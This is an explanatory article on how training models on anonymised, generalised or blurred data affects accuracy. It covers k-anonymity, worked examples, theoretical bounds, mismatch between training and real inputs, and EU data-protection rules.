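# The accuracy cost of training deep learning models on anonymised or heavily generalised data

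## What anonymised data is and how its accuracy cost is measured

Anonymised data is information about people that has been altered to prevent anyone from identifying them. Organisations often anonymise data before using it to train a machine-learning model, a program that learns patterns from examples. A deep learning model learns these patterns with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings are adjusted during training. Anonymising data removes detail, some of which the model may need. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020) write in *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* that training on anonymised data typically causes a significant drop in accuracy. The size of the drop depends on which details are removed and how researchers test the trained model.

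### One table in four forms

Suppose a clinic has records of six patients and wants a model to predict diagnosis from age and postcode. The table shows the raw data, as the clinic collected it, and three altered versions. An x stands for a deleted digit.

| Diagnosis | Raw | Pseudonymised | Generalised to 2-anonymity | Generalised, one record suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Anna, 34, 4120 | P17, 34, 4120 | 30–39, 412x | 30–39, 412x |
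| Asthma | Ben, 38, 4127 | P52, 38, 4127 | 30–39, 412x | 30–39, 412x |
| Diabetes | Carla, 52, 4302 | P08, 52, 4302 | 50–99, 4xxx | 50–59, 430x |
| Asthma | David, 55, 4305 | P91, 55, 4305 | 50–99, 4xxx | 50–59, 430x |
| Diabetes | Elif, 58, 4308 | P33, 58, 4308 | 50–99, 4xxx | 50–59, 430x |
| Diabetes | Farid, 91, 4126 | P64, 91, 4126 | 50–99, 4xxx | whole record deleted |

In the pseudonymised version, a code replaces each name, and the clinic keeps the list that links codes to people. This barely affects the model's accuracy, because names rarely help to predict a disease, but it also gives patients little protection. A neighbour who knows that Farid is 91 and lives in postcode 4126 can still find his row. Age and postcode are quasi-identifiers, attributes that do not identify a person on their own but can in combination. Clifton and Tassa, in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*,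 cite an estimate that birthdate, gender and postcode together may be unique for 87% of the US population.

Generalising, or coarsening, replaces an exact value with a broader one: 34 becomes 30–39, and 4120 becomes 412x. (Machine-learning researchers also use "generalisation" in an unrelated sense, for a model's performance on new data.) The usual target is k-anonymity, which *k-Anonymity in Practice* (Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues, 2021) defines as each record sharing its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. Records that share those values form a group. The fourth column has one group of two and one of four, so it meets the rule for k = 2. Someone who knows Carla's age and postcode can still find her group, but cannot tell which row in it is hers. According to Goldsteen and colleagues, the chance of picking the right record is at most 1/k if the data is anonymised correctly.

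This version loses so much detail because nobody else is near Farid in age. He can join a group only if the age band covers 50 to 99 and the postcode keeps only its first digit. Carla, David and Elif then lose the same detail. The clinic could instead suppress Farid's record by deleting it. The other three would get back a ten-year age band and two digits of postcode, but the training data would contain no patient over 58. Suppression can also blank a single cell and leave the rest of the record. Clifton and Tassa treat it as the extreme case of generalising, since a blank stands for any value the column could hold.

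The choice of algorithm matters as well as k. In the table, Anna and Ben keep their ten-year age band while the older patients do not. Slijepčević and colleagues call this local generalisation. A global method coarsens a whole column to the same level, so Anna and Ben would also have lost two digits of their postcode because of Farid's record.

### Images, text and speech

For images, the nearest counterpart to coarsening a column in a table is obfuscation, which means blurring, pixelating or masking part of the image, usually the face and sometimes the whole body. A light blur keeps the outline and loses the detail, much like a broad age band. A black box works like suppression. Realistic replacement instead swaps the real face or body for a generated one, so the picture still looks like a picture of a person.

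In text, software or human readers find names, addresses, dates and similar details and delete them, replace them with a general label such as "patient", or substitute invented ones. A letter with invented names is pseudonymised, as the table defines it, because the rest of the letter may still identify the person. In speech, software shifts the pitch and timbre of the voice or has a synthetic voice speak the same words.

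None of these treatments has a number like k. Goldsteen and colleagues note that classic k-anonymity methods work only on structured data. Their own method works poorly when a table has very many columns or when most of its rows are unique, and an image or a medical letter is an extreme case of both. Studies of such data therefore describe the treatment, such as the strength of the blur or which words were removed, but often cannot show how well it hides anyone. Synthetic data (artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones) and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the output) are separate approaches with their own accuracy losses.

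Even k-anonymity gives only partial protection. Both patients in their thirties have asthma, so anyone who knows that Anna is one of them learns her diagnosis without finding her row. Blurring doesn't guarantee privacy either, since software can sometimes recognise a person from a blurred face. A method that reduces accuracy only slightly may therefore also add little privacy.

### Why organisations anonymise

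The main reason to train on anonymised data is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, and its Recital 26 excludes anonymous information. California's consumer privacy law has a similar exemption for "deidentified" information, as Goldsteen and colleagues point out. A company that trains on truly anonymous data avoids the GDPR's obligations for that training, although it still needs a legal basis for anonymising the data. Another reason is the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) describes a fine of 2.75 million euros against a tax agency that had fed applicants' citizenship into a fraud-detection model. The model would have worked equally well with a coarser fact, whether the applicant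 was a resident. For generative AI, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, includes anonymising or pseudonymising scraped data among the ways to meet the same principle in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

In late 2026 the EU was considering changes to what counts as anonymous data. The European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data, which would exempt more data from the GDPR without heavy coarsening. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They wanted to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's news report the next day, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The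 European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the existing definition still applied.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft open for comments until 30 October, interpret that definition. Under this reading, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. If the clinic sends pseudonymised records to an independent research institute, the data remains personal for the clinic, which has the list of codes. It may be anonymous for the institute if the institute has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice but need not be zero.

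The draft's technical tests are harder to pass than k-anonymity. One of them requires that no combination of attribute values belong to only one person, and it counts every attribute, including the diagnosis. David is the only asthma patient in his group in both generalised versions of the table, so both would fail. The clinic would then have to examine whether someone could single David out, because failing the test does not by itself make the data personal. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and anonymised data can become personal again once the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant. Both points probably push organisations to use coarser data than a low k would require, which raises the accuracy cost.

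### Three ways to test a model

To measure the accuracy loss, researchers train a model on raw data and score it on raw data it has not seen. They then train the same model on anonymised data and score it again. The loss is the first score minus the second, in percentage points. For the second score, they must choose between raw and anonymised test data, depending on which kind the model would receive in use.

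In a matched test, researchers train a model on anonymised data and test it on data anonymised in the same way. Slijepčević and colleagues anonymised four datasets with values of k from 2 to 100, then trained classifiers on part of each anonymised dataset and tested them on the rest. This set-up fits an organisation that never sees exact values. Staab and colleagues designed a scheme of this kind for forms, in which the organisation works out suitable bands from a small number of fully detailed records and then asks everyone only for, say, an age group and a highest diploma. People give the same coarse answers when the model is being trained and when it later makes decisions about them.

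A matched test can understate the accuracy loss when anonymisation involves suppression. If Farid's record was in the test set, suppression deletes it, so the model is never tested on the kind of patient least represented in its training data.

In a raw test, researchers train on anonymised data and test on unaltered data. This reflects what happens when a company trains a model on a hospital's anonymised records and sells it to doctors who enter exact ages, or when a car's software is trained on images of blurred pedestrians and then used around people whose faces are visible. Raw tests are harder to run on tables, because a model trained on the category "30–39" cannot take the number 34 as input. Goldsteen and colleagues solve this by giving every record in a group the values of one real record from that group. Anna and Ben might both enter the training data as 38-year-olds from 4127, and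 the finished model then accepts any age. An earlier method by LeFevre and colleagues requires the user to recode each new case before the model can handle it, which makes the test a matched one again.

Conversely, a model can be trained on raw data and tested on anonymised data. This applies when users anonymise the data they give to an existing model. A city might blur the faces in its video before running an off-the-shelf pedestrian detector on it, or a clinic might strip names from letters before sending them to an outside language model. The drop in accuracy shows how much worse the finished model performs on anonymised inputs. It is not an accuracy loss in the sense above, because the model was not trained on anonymised data, and a model that does badly here might do well after retraining.

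Results from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same dataset and the same k. Results from models given different columns are not comparable either. Slijepčević and colleagues deleted every attribute except the quasi-identifiers and the one to predict, so that no other attribute could make up for the lost detail. This isolates the effect of anonymising, but it probably overstates how much accuracy a clinic would lose if its model could also use laboratory values, which k-anonymity leaves unchanged.

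### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. The significance of a drop in accuracy depends on how well one could score without learning from the data. Suppose a model that diagnoses a disease falls from 85% to 80% accuracy. If half the patients have the disease, guessing scores 50%, so the model has lost five points of a 35-point lead, or a seventh. If 76% of the patients are healthy, answering "healthy" every time scores 76%, so the model has lost five points of a nine-point lead, which is more than half.

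Slijepčević and colleagues report every result next to a zero-rule baseline, which is the score from always guessing the most common class. In one of their runs, on US census records, a model trained on heavily anonymised data fell to that baseline. The raw accuracy of such a model can still be fairly high, so a loss is hard to interpret without the baseline.

Small test sets also make accuracy losses hard to measure. One of their datasets, on breast lesions, has 830 records, of which 30%, or 249, are set aside for testing. At an accuracy of around 80%, the random choice of patients for a test set of that size typically moves the score by two or three points. The difference between two models usually varies less if both are tested on the same patients, but a one-point loss on such a set is still weak evidence that anonymisation lowered accuracy.

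Many studies report other scores that are calculated from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds.

- F1 combines the two into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
- Average precision (AP), common in work on finding objects in images, is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, from the detector's most confident answers to its least confident.

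The program in the example above is 76% accurate, but it never finds a sick patient, so its recall and F1 for the disease are both zero.

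## Why coarser data lowers the best achievable accuracy

The best achievable accuracy is the accuracy of an ideal predictor that has the same attributes as the trained model and unlimited training data. Even this predictor makes mistakes, because two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses. A trained model can fall short of this limit because it had too few records to learn from. More records or a better algorithm may fix that, but neither can raise the limit. Coarsening the attributes can lower the limit but can never raise it.

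Let x be a person's raw attributes, y the label that the model has to predict, and g(x) the coarsened attributes, so that g turns the age 34 into 30–39. Someone who holds the raw data can coarsen x and then apply any predictor that works from g(x), with exactly the same results. They can also use predictors that depend on the exact age. The best predictor from x is therefore at least as good as the best predictor from g(x), for any type of model and any way of scoring it. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) states the same inequality for randomly degraded data, where it holds because someone with the raw data could add the same noise.

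In information theory, the data-processing inequality states that I(y; g(x)) ≤ I(y; x), so processing x into g(x) cannot add information about y. Here I(y; x) is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about y. The two sides are equal only if knowing the exact x does not improve predictions of y once g(x) is known, that is, P(y | x) = P(y | g(x)). For example, if a disease is equally common at every age within each ten-year band, such as 30 to 39, replacing exact ages with those bands loses no information about the disease. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that a transformation leaves the best achievable expected score unchanged under every way of scoring predictions if and only if it meets this condition.

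Grouping a real attribute into bands usually lowers the best achievable accuracy, but narrow bands lower it very little. People aged 34 and 35 have nearly the same risk of most diseases, so two-year age bands should have almost no effect. Györfi and colleagues prove that, for any score with a bounded penalty, the gap between the best achievable scores on coarsened and raw data shrinks to zero as the coarsened data approaches the raw data. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the gap shrinks, however, so a clinic cannot use it to decide how wide its bands should be.

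Preserving accuracy requires less than the general condition, because the most accurate prediction is always the most likely label. Merging several values leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged as long as they all have the same most likely label.

### Four occupations merged in two ways

Suppose a model has to predict whether people work nights from their occupation alone. The data covers four equally common occupations, and the share of people who work nights is 90% for hospital nurses, 10% for dental nurses, 80% for security guards and 20% for receptionists. The best predictor answers "yes" for hospital nurses and security guards and "no" for the other two. It is right for 90% of each group of nurses and for 80% of both the guards and the receptionists, so its overall accuracy is 85%.

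An organisation that wants larger groups might merge hospital nurses with dental nurses, and guards with receptionists. Half of the people in each merged category then work nights, so the best achievable accuracy drops to 50%. If the organisation instead merges hospital nurses with guards, and dental nurses with receptionists, 85% of the first category and 15% of the second work nights. The best predictor assigns night work to everyone in the first category and no one in the second, and its accuracy stays at 85%.

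Both mergers turn four categories into two of equal size, so each person has the same number of others to hide among. Most people would find the merger that loses everything natural, since it puts nurses with nurses. Accuracy therefore need not fall smoothly as data gets coarser. It can hold steady through several steps, then drop when a step merges values with opposite labels or erases a predictive attribute.

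Even the better merger loses some information. A hospital nurse's 90% chance of working nights and a guard's 80% chance both become 85%. This doesn't change a yes-or-no prediction, but it would matter to a bus company that wanted to offer a night service only to occupations where at least 88% of people work nights.

### What information-loss scores miss

Researchers often compare anonymisation methods by an "information loss" score, which they can calculate without training a model. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a 2018 survey that counted 78 such scores. According to Slijepčević and colleagues, theoretical studies of how k-anonymity affects data quality have mostly relied on such scores.

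A common measure of information loss is the normalised certainty penalty. For a numerical attribute, it is the width of the band divided by the width of the whole column. If ages run from 0 to 100, the band 50–59 scores 0.09 and the band 50–99 scores 0.49. For a categorical attribute, it is the number of original values in the merged category divided by the number in the column, and a value left unchanged scores zero. Both mergers of the occupations put two of the four values into each category, so they both score 0.5. The formula does not use the label, so it cannot distinguish a harmless merger from a very damaging one. The discernibility metric, which penalises each record by the size of its group, has the same weakness.

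Some scores do take the label into account. One is the classification metric, which Iyengar proposed and Zhang, Mohammed and colleagues (2015) describe in *Feature Selection for Classification under Anonymity Constraint*. It counts one penalty for each suppressed record and one for each record whose label is in the minority within its group. The table shows these scores for 1,000 people in the four occupations.

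| | Four occupations | Nurses merged, guards with receptionists | Hospital nurses with guards, dental nurses with receptionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable accuracy | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Normalised certainty penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discernibility metric, average per record | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| Classification metric, total | 150 | 500 | 150 |
| Mutual information with the label, in bits | 0.40 | 0 | 0.39 |

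The two mergers also differ in how much mutual information they lose. Györfi and colleagues show that coarsening lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most √(L/2), where L is the mutual information lost, in natural units (bits × 0.693). Merging the nurses loses 0.40 bits, so the limit is 37 percentage points, close to the true loss of 35. The other merger loses 0.014 bits, so the limit is 7 points, although the true loss is zero. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out a large loss than for estimating a small one.

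Staab and colleagues give a similar privacy example, in which a medical attribute has four values, two of which mean that the patient needs medication. If the data holder merges those two, anyone who sees the coarsened record learns whether the patient needs medication. If the data holder instead merges each of them with one of the other two values, the record no longer reveals this. The penalty is 0.5 in both cases. In the occupation example, too, the merger that preserves accuracy reveals more, because it lets an outsider guess who works nights and be right 85% of the time. This conflict between accuracy and privacy is hard to avoid when the label is itself the private fact.

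Differences of this size also occur in real data. In *AEGIS*, Laskar, Ramezani Khozestani and colleagues (2025) masked a 5,000-row air-quality table in 50 ways by banding values, blurring numbers and deleting columns. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, reached 84% accuracy with the best masking but only 53% with the masking picked by one automatic selection method. Selecting by how nearly each attribute determines the label gave 81%, so choosing the masking to suit the task can prevent much of the loss. However, this measure scores each attribute separately, so it could miss attributes that predict the label only in combination.

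### When coarsening helps

The best achievable accuracy is the accuracy a model could reach with unlimited training data. With few records, a model trained on coarser data can be more accurate than one trained on the more detailed data, because each of its estimates is based on data from more people.

With only three training records for each of the same four occupations, a simple model predicts whichever answer is more common among the three. In about 10% of samples, at least two of the three guards will be day workers, and the model will give the wrong answer for guards in general. Averaged over all possible samples, its accuracy is 80.8%, about four points below the ceiling. If the analyst merges hospital nurses with guards and dental nurses with receptionists, each prediction uses six records. The model then picks the wrong answer in only 2.5% of cases (with a coin toss to settle ties),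 and its expected accuracy rises to 83.2%. With thirty records per occupation, both versions come very close to 85%, and merging no longer gives an advantage.

Goldsteen and colleagues measured an apparent gain of this kind in 2020. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, on applications to nursery schools. Its accuracy was 68% with raw training data and 74% after they anonymised the data with k = 100. The tree trained on raw data had most likely learned accidental patterns that coarsening removed.

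Such gains are a weak argument for anonymising, because an analyst with the raw data can also merge categories and keep only the mergers that help. Anonymisation imposes mergers chosen to hide people. Merging the two kinds of nurse with each other, and the guards with the receptionists, would give 50% accuracy whether there were three records per occupation or three million.

### Why the loss steepens with the number of attributes

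k-anonymity applies to combinations of quasi-identifiers, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Suppose each attribute is a yes-or-no fact that is true of half the population and independent of the others. With d attributes there are 2^d combinations, or cells, and n records fill them with n/2^d records each on average. To meet the rule without any coarsening, the table needs at least k records in every occupied cell, so 2^d can be no more than about n/k.

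For a million records and k = 10, n/k is 100,000. The largest power of two below that is 2^16, or 65,536, so the data holder can keep about 16 binary attributes intact. This is slightly optimistic, because each combination of values would have 15 records on average, but around 6% of combinations would by chance have fewer than ten. A seventeenth attribute would bring the average below eight. Each further attribute doubles the number of records required. Twenty attributes require more than ten million records, and 33 attributes have 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive.

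Coarsening does little to help with such data, because a yes-or-no attribute has no intermediate level. Zhang and colleagues point out that merging its two values amounts to deleting the column. The data holder then has to decide which columns to keep, and this matters as much as the choice of which occupations to merge. Zhang and colleagues' toy table records which of five search words each of six shoppers used, and the task is to predict who bought something. Keeping either of two different sets of three words makes the table 2-anonymous, with groups of four and two shoppers. The best rule is right about five of the six shoppers with one set and three with the other.

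Images are far beyond this limit. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each with 256 possible levels, so practically every photograph is unique. k-anonymity allows at most n/k groups, however the data is distributed. If every pixel value counted as a quasi-identifier, a million photographs at k = 10 could keep at most 100,000 distinct versions. Seventeen bits are enough to number these versions, compared with the 1.2 million bits in a raw image.

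Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, turns this kind of counting into a proof. He supposes that the data holder coarsens each of d attributes to a range covering a fixed fraction f of the records. If the attributes are independent, a random record falls into a given cell with probability f^d, which approaches zero as d grows. He shows that the chance that a cell containing at least one person contains at least two also approaches zero for any f below 1, so with wider ranges it only takes more attributes for that chance to become small.

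He illustrates the result with f = 0.5, so each attribute reveals only which half of the population a person belongs to. With 30 attributes and six billion people, roughly the world population at the time, his formula gives a 98% chance that an occupied cell holds at least two people. The chance falls to 31% with 33 attributes and 8% with 35. For the 300 million people of the United States, it falls to the same levels with about four fewer attributes. The chance that the whole table is 2-anonymous is lower still, because every occupied cell must hold at least two people.

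Aggarwal shows that grouping the most similar people instead of using fixed ranges also fails when there are many attributes. He measures the information lost in a group as the distance between its two most different members, divided by the largest distance in the whole dataset. With independent attributes, the typical distance between two people grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of attributes, while the gap between a person's nearest and farthest neighbour stays bounded. With enough attributes, the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the farthest, so merging the two most similar people loses nearly as much detail as merging any two. The ratio approaches 1, and Aggarwal concludes that k-anonymity then removes all the information that distinguishes records.

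Real attributes are not independent, which weakens the result. Aggarwal also tested artificial tables of 10,000 clustered records, with each attribute coarsened to two ranges. More records stayed 2-anonymous when there were more clusters, but beyond 45 attributes almost none did. In simulated shopping baskets, the share of 2-anonymous customers fell sharply once 15 to 20 products counted as quasi-identifiers.

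Aggarwal's measure of loss also does not depend on the label, like the normalised certainty penalty. If a task depends on only five attributes and the data holder keeps those intact, removing the others does not change the best achievable accuracy. His argument is therefore evidence of a large accuracy loss mainly for tasks in which many attributes each contribute a little, such as recognising an object from its pixels.

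Another way to limit the loss is to treat fewer attributes as quasi-identifiers. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, note that data stays more useful if its holder can realistically assume that intruders do not know certain attributes. They add that only records whose combination of values occurs fewer than k times need changing. With hundreds of quasi-identifiers, though, nearly every combination is rare, so nearly every record needs changing. The EDPB's draft test, which counts every attribute, would also make it harder to keep the list of quasi-identifiers short.

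### The collapse on shopping data

Purchase100 is the kind of dataset Aggarwal warned about. Each record shows which of 600 products a shopper bought, and the model has to assign the shopper to one of 100 types. In 2020 Goldsteen and colleagues reached 66% accuracy with raw training data. After anonymising the data, they could not get above 24%, even with k = 2, the lowest value that offers any protection, and a method that forms groups to suit the model. A model trained with differential privacy reached 42% on the same task, so part of the loss is specific to k-anonymity.

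The drop in the best achievable accuracy may not explain the whole loss, because the model was trained on groups of identical records and then had to classify shoppers by their actual purchases. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (2026) also reports large losses under this kind of mismatch, but finds that preparing the data suitably can recover much of the lost accuracy.

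## What happens when training data is altered and real inputs are not

A model trained on anonymised data loses accuracy partly because the data lacks detail and partly because the inputs it receives in use look different from the ones it learned from, as with the shoppers in Purchase100. Testing on raw data measures both losses together, and we need three scores to separate them. Let S(anonymised, raw) be the score of a model trained on anonymised data and tested on raw data, and likewise for the other combinations.

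- Total loss on a raw test = S(raw, raw) − S(anonymised, raw)
- (a) Matched loss = S(raw, raw) − S(anonymised, anonymised)
- (b) Mismatch loss = S(anonymised, anonymised) − S(anonymised, raw)

The total is the sum of (a) and (b), because the score from the matched test cancels out.

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, measured all three scores on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, most of them animals and objects. They blurred any faces in the pictures and trained 15 neural networks. Mean accuracy was 70.0% when the networks were trained and tested on raw images, 69.4% when they were trained and tested on blurred images, and 69.1% when they were trained on blurred images and tested on raw ones. The total loss of 0.9 points is the sum of a matched loss of 0.6 and a mismatch loss of 0.3.

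The mismatch loss can also be negative. Raw inputs are unfamiliar to the model but contain more detail, and if the detail helps more than the unfamiliarity hurts, the model scores higher on the raw test than on the matched one. Similarly, someone who learned to identify dog breeds from blurry photographs might well do better with sharp ones. Suppression in tables instead lowers the raw score relative to the matched one, because the raw test includes the unusual people who were removed from the matched test.

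*Privacy-Preserving Portrait Matting* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports both losses and gains in accuracy. Portrait matting means separating a person from the background pixel by pixel, as video-call software does to replace the room behind a speaker. The table shows the error of five models on the same 500 portraits, with and without blurred faces. Lower error is better, so a loss is an increase in error.

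| Model | Trained and tested on raw | Trained and tested on blurred | Trained on blurred, tested on raw | Matched loss | Mismatch loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 17.13 | 21.56 | 24.33 | 4.43 | 2.77 | 7.20 |
| HATT | 22.93 | 25.99 | 26.50 | 3.06 | 0.51 | 3.57 |
| GFM | 10.73 | 13.20 | 13.08 | 2.47 | −0.12 | 2.35 |
| LF | 31.22 | 42.95 | 30.84 | 11.73 | −12.11 | −0.38 |
| P3M-Net | 9.06 | 8.73 | 9.22 | −0.33 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

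LF loses nothing on raw portraits. Its large apparent loss in the matched test arises because blurred faces are hard for this model, whose error on them is 41.01 even after training on raw images. SHM has the largest total loss. It first roughly locates the person and then refines the outline, and Li and colleagues suspect that blur causes mistakes in the first step that the second cannot correct. The figures have no margins of error, so the differences of less than one point may be due to chance.

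Some models in the same study receive a rough map of the outline along with each portrait. Blurring the training faces hardly affected these models, and it even lowered IndexNet's error on raw portraits from 5.85 to 5.22. The researchers guess that blurred pixels near the outline acted as random noise and made the model more robust.

### Exact values and coarse categories

In tabular data, the mismatch can stop a model from working at all. A neural network usually receives a category as a set of on/off inputs, one for each value in the training data. If those values were age bands, an exact age turns on none of the inputs. Some software then rejects the record, and some treats the age as blank. *Systematic Evaluation of Probabilistic k-Anonymity for Privacy Preserving Micro-data Publishing and Analysis* (Senavirathne and Torra, 2021) notes that the model's owner therefore has to supply a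 program that converts users' exact values into the coarse format.

Converting real inputs to the bands used in training is easy when a whole column uses the same bands, and much harder after local generalisation. In the clinic's 2-anonymous table, the only age bands are 30–39 and 50–99, so a patient aged 45 fits neither. The postcode 4126 fits both 412x and 4xxx, and the right choice depends on the patient's age.

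Another solution is to replace each band with a number, such as its midpoint, as Slijepčević and colleagues did after their first runs had treated the bands as text. The model then accepts any age. With bands of equal width, this can reduce the mismatch loss to zero. The midpoints of 30–39 and 40–49 are 34.5 and 44.5, and a decision tree that splits halfway between them splits at 39.5, the boundary between the bands. Someone aged 34 therefore gets the same prediction as the band 30–39.

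When the bands are unequal, a model trained on them can give wrong predictions for exact ages. The midpoints of the clinic's two bands are 34.5 and 74.5, so a tree that uses only age splits at 54.5, predicting asthma below that age and diabetes above it. Carla, who is 52 and has diabetes, gets the right diagnosis if the clinic enters her band but the wrong one if it enters her exact age. The clinic could avoid this mistake by publishing each group's average age instead of its band. The averages are 36 and 64, so the tree would split at 50 and classify Carla correctly from her exact age.

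*Using Anonymized Data for Classification* (2009) develops a more general method along these lines. It treats each coarse value as uncertain and proposes collecting, during anonymisation, the statistics that a classifier will need. Classifiers that compare a new person with the most similar people in the training data have difficulty measuring the distance between an exact record and a coarse one. *K-Nearest Neighbor Classification Using Anatomized Data* (2016) describes earlier work that estimated this distance with a Taylor approximation, a standard way to replace a complicated formula with a simpler one.

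Senavirathne and Torra prefer to swap exact values among similar people, which avoids coarse values. They argue that a training record need not be true of any one person, as long as the table preserves the relationship between the attributes and the label. Goldsteen and colleagues' method, which gives everyone in a group the values of one real member, also keeps the inputs in their original format. Neither method is guaranteed to eliminate the mismatch loss, because the combinations of values in the training data still differ from those of real people.

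### Blur as a false cue

A mismatch in images is easier to overlook, because a network given an unblurred photograph still produces an answer. Anonymisation software blurs people and leaves everything else sharp. A network trained to find people in such images learns to use whatever distinguishes them from the background. A blurred patch does so very reliably, and it is simpler to detect than the many shapes of a human body. The photographs the network receives in use have no such patches, so it may miss people in plain view.

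A matched test cannot reveal this fault, because blur marks the people in the test images too. Accuracy may fall only slightly, or even rise, in a matched test while falling very sharply on unaltered images.

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, blurred the whole bodies of pedestrians in street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They trained a network on these images to outline people and vehicles, then tested it on unaltered scenes. Average precision for people fell from 35.0 to 2.1. With grey masks instead of blur, it fell to 0.7.

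The network might have collapsed even without learning blur as a false cue, because it had hardly any clear examples of pedestrians to learn from. Two other results from the study are better evidence of false cues. First, blurring only faces made a network worse at finding whole people in everyday photographs, although their bodies remained visible. Hukkelås and Lindseth think it had probably learned to associate blur with people. Second, replacing people with realistic generated bodies gave an average precision of 20.3, compared with 0.7 for grey masks. The software generated each body using only the surroundings and an estimate of the pose, so apart from the pose, it removed as much information about the person as a mask does. Much of the loss from masking therefore seems to come from what the mask looks like.

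Yang and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind in the reverse case, where networks were trained on raw images and tested on altered ones. Covering faces with a grey patch in the average colour of the training images reduced the share of pictures whose correct category was among the network's five best guesses from 90.7% to 89.6%. A blue patch reduced it to 89.2%. Both patches hide the same pixels, so the extra 0.4-point drop cannot come from missing information. Blurring, which leaves some of the face's detail in place, reduced the share to 89.9%.

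Blur does little harm if it covers only a few pixels or is only weakly related to the answer. Only 17% of the ImageNet pictures contain a face, and a blurred face rarely indicates the category, so a mismatch loss of just 0.3 points is unsurprising. *R-LiViT* (2025), which presents a traffic dataset from roadside cameras, trained three detectors on anonymised images, tested them on raw ones and found no clear loss. Average precision for people changed from 37.65 to 37.55 for one detector, from 34.59 to 34.67 for another and from 31.88 to 31.29 for the third, all within the normal variation between training runs. The training started from existing detectors, which had probably already learned from other pictures what people look like, and this may have protected them from the false cue.

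### Does retraining on anonymised images help?

If a model trained on raw images has to work with anonymised ones, retraining it on anonymised images seems the obvious remedy. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, tested this on the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. They blurred the faces in five datasets and ran six models on each. Mean average precision was 58.07 with raw images throughout. It fell to 56.68 when they blurred only the test images, and rose to 57.44 when they also retrained the models on blurred images. Retraining thus recovered 0.76 of the 1.39 points. The remaining 0.63 points are the matched loss. (The scores listed for individual models average about five points lower than these means, but the gaps between them are nearly the same.)

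The gain from retraining was sometimes much larger. On pictures from an airport, the model with the best overall results fell from 62.3 to 56.4 and recovered to 61.1 after retraining. The study did not test the retrained models on raw images, so it cannot show the mismatch loss defined above. Its losses were small partly because the pictures are small and clothing and build remain visible. Those visible cues also mean that blurring a face gives little protection against someone with pictures from another camera.

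*Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026), a newer study, got a different result. It concerns a system that helps a German state police office check identity documents. An investigator scans a document, and the system finds similar ones from closed cases. The police must anonymise those older documents before storing them. The researchers trained one model on raw images and others wholly or partly on pixelated, blurred or masked ones. They used the police documents and two public datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of scanned papers.

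On both public datasets, the model trained on raw images did best in every retrieval test. When the researchers searched pixelated portraits with a raw portrait, that model scored 73.2, compared with 57.0 for the best adapted model and 45.4 for the model trained only on pixelated portraits. Adapted models did better only on the police documents, where the researchers had altered all text, faces and barcodes, and only when the scanned document was also anonymised. In that case, with masking, for example, the best adapted model scored 40.8 and the unadapted model scored 34.2.

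These scores favour the unadapted model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because a search result counted as correct if that model had ranked it in the top 5% before anonymisation. The test therefore measures how far the system's behaviour stays the same, which matters to investigators used to it, but not whether the results are the most useful.

The study also includes a test without this bias, in which the models classified anonymised portraits by gender. On blurred portraits, the model trained only on blurred portraits scored 93.4% and the unadapted model 89.9%. With pixelation and masking, however, the unadapted model beat the fully adapted one by 1.6 and 2.7 points respectively. Results on scanned papers were also mixed. Retraining on anonymised images is worth trying, but it can make a model worse, probably because the model never learns features that are still partly visible in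 the altered images.

### What a deployer can do

An organisation that has trained a model on anonymised data can alter the model's real inputs in the same way, which leaves only the matched loss. If it uses raw inputs instead, the mismatch loss is added. Raw inputs are the better choice if the mismatch loss is negative, as with the LF model for portraits.

Altering real inputs to match the training data is easy for a table with fixed bands, since a short program can turn 34 into 30–39. With photographs, the organisation needs software that finds and blurs every face, and any face it misses will differ from the blurred faces in the training data. Dietlmeier and colleagues estimate that their face detector missed about 10% of faces in three of the five datasets. Altering the inputs makes no sense when the model's task is to find what would be hidden. A car would have to detect pedestrians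 before it could blur them, and name-finding software trained on letters with the names removed would have to find the names in real letters before it could remove them.

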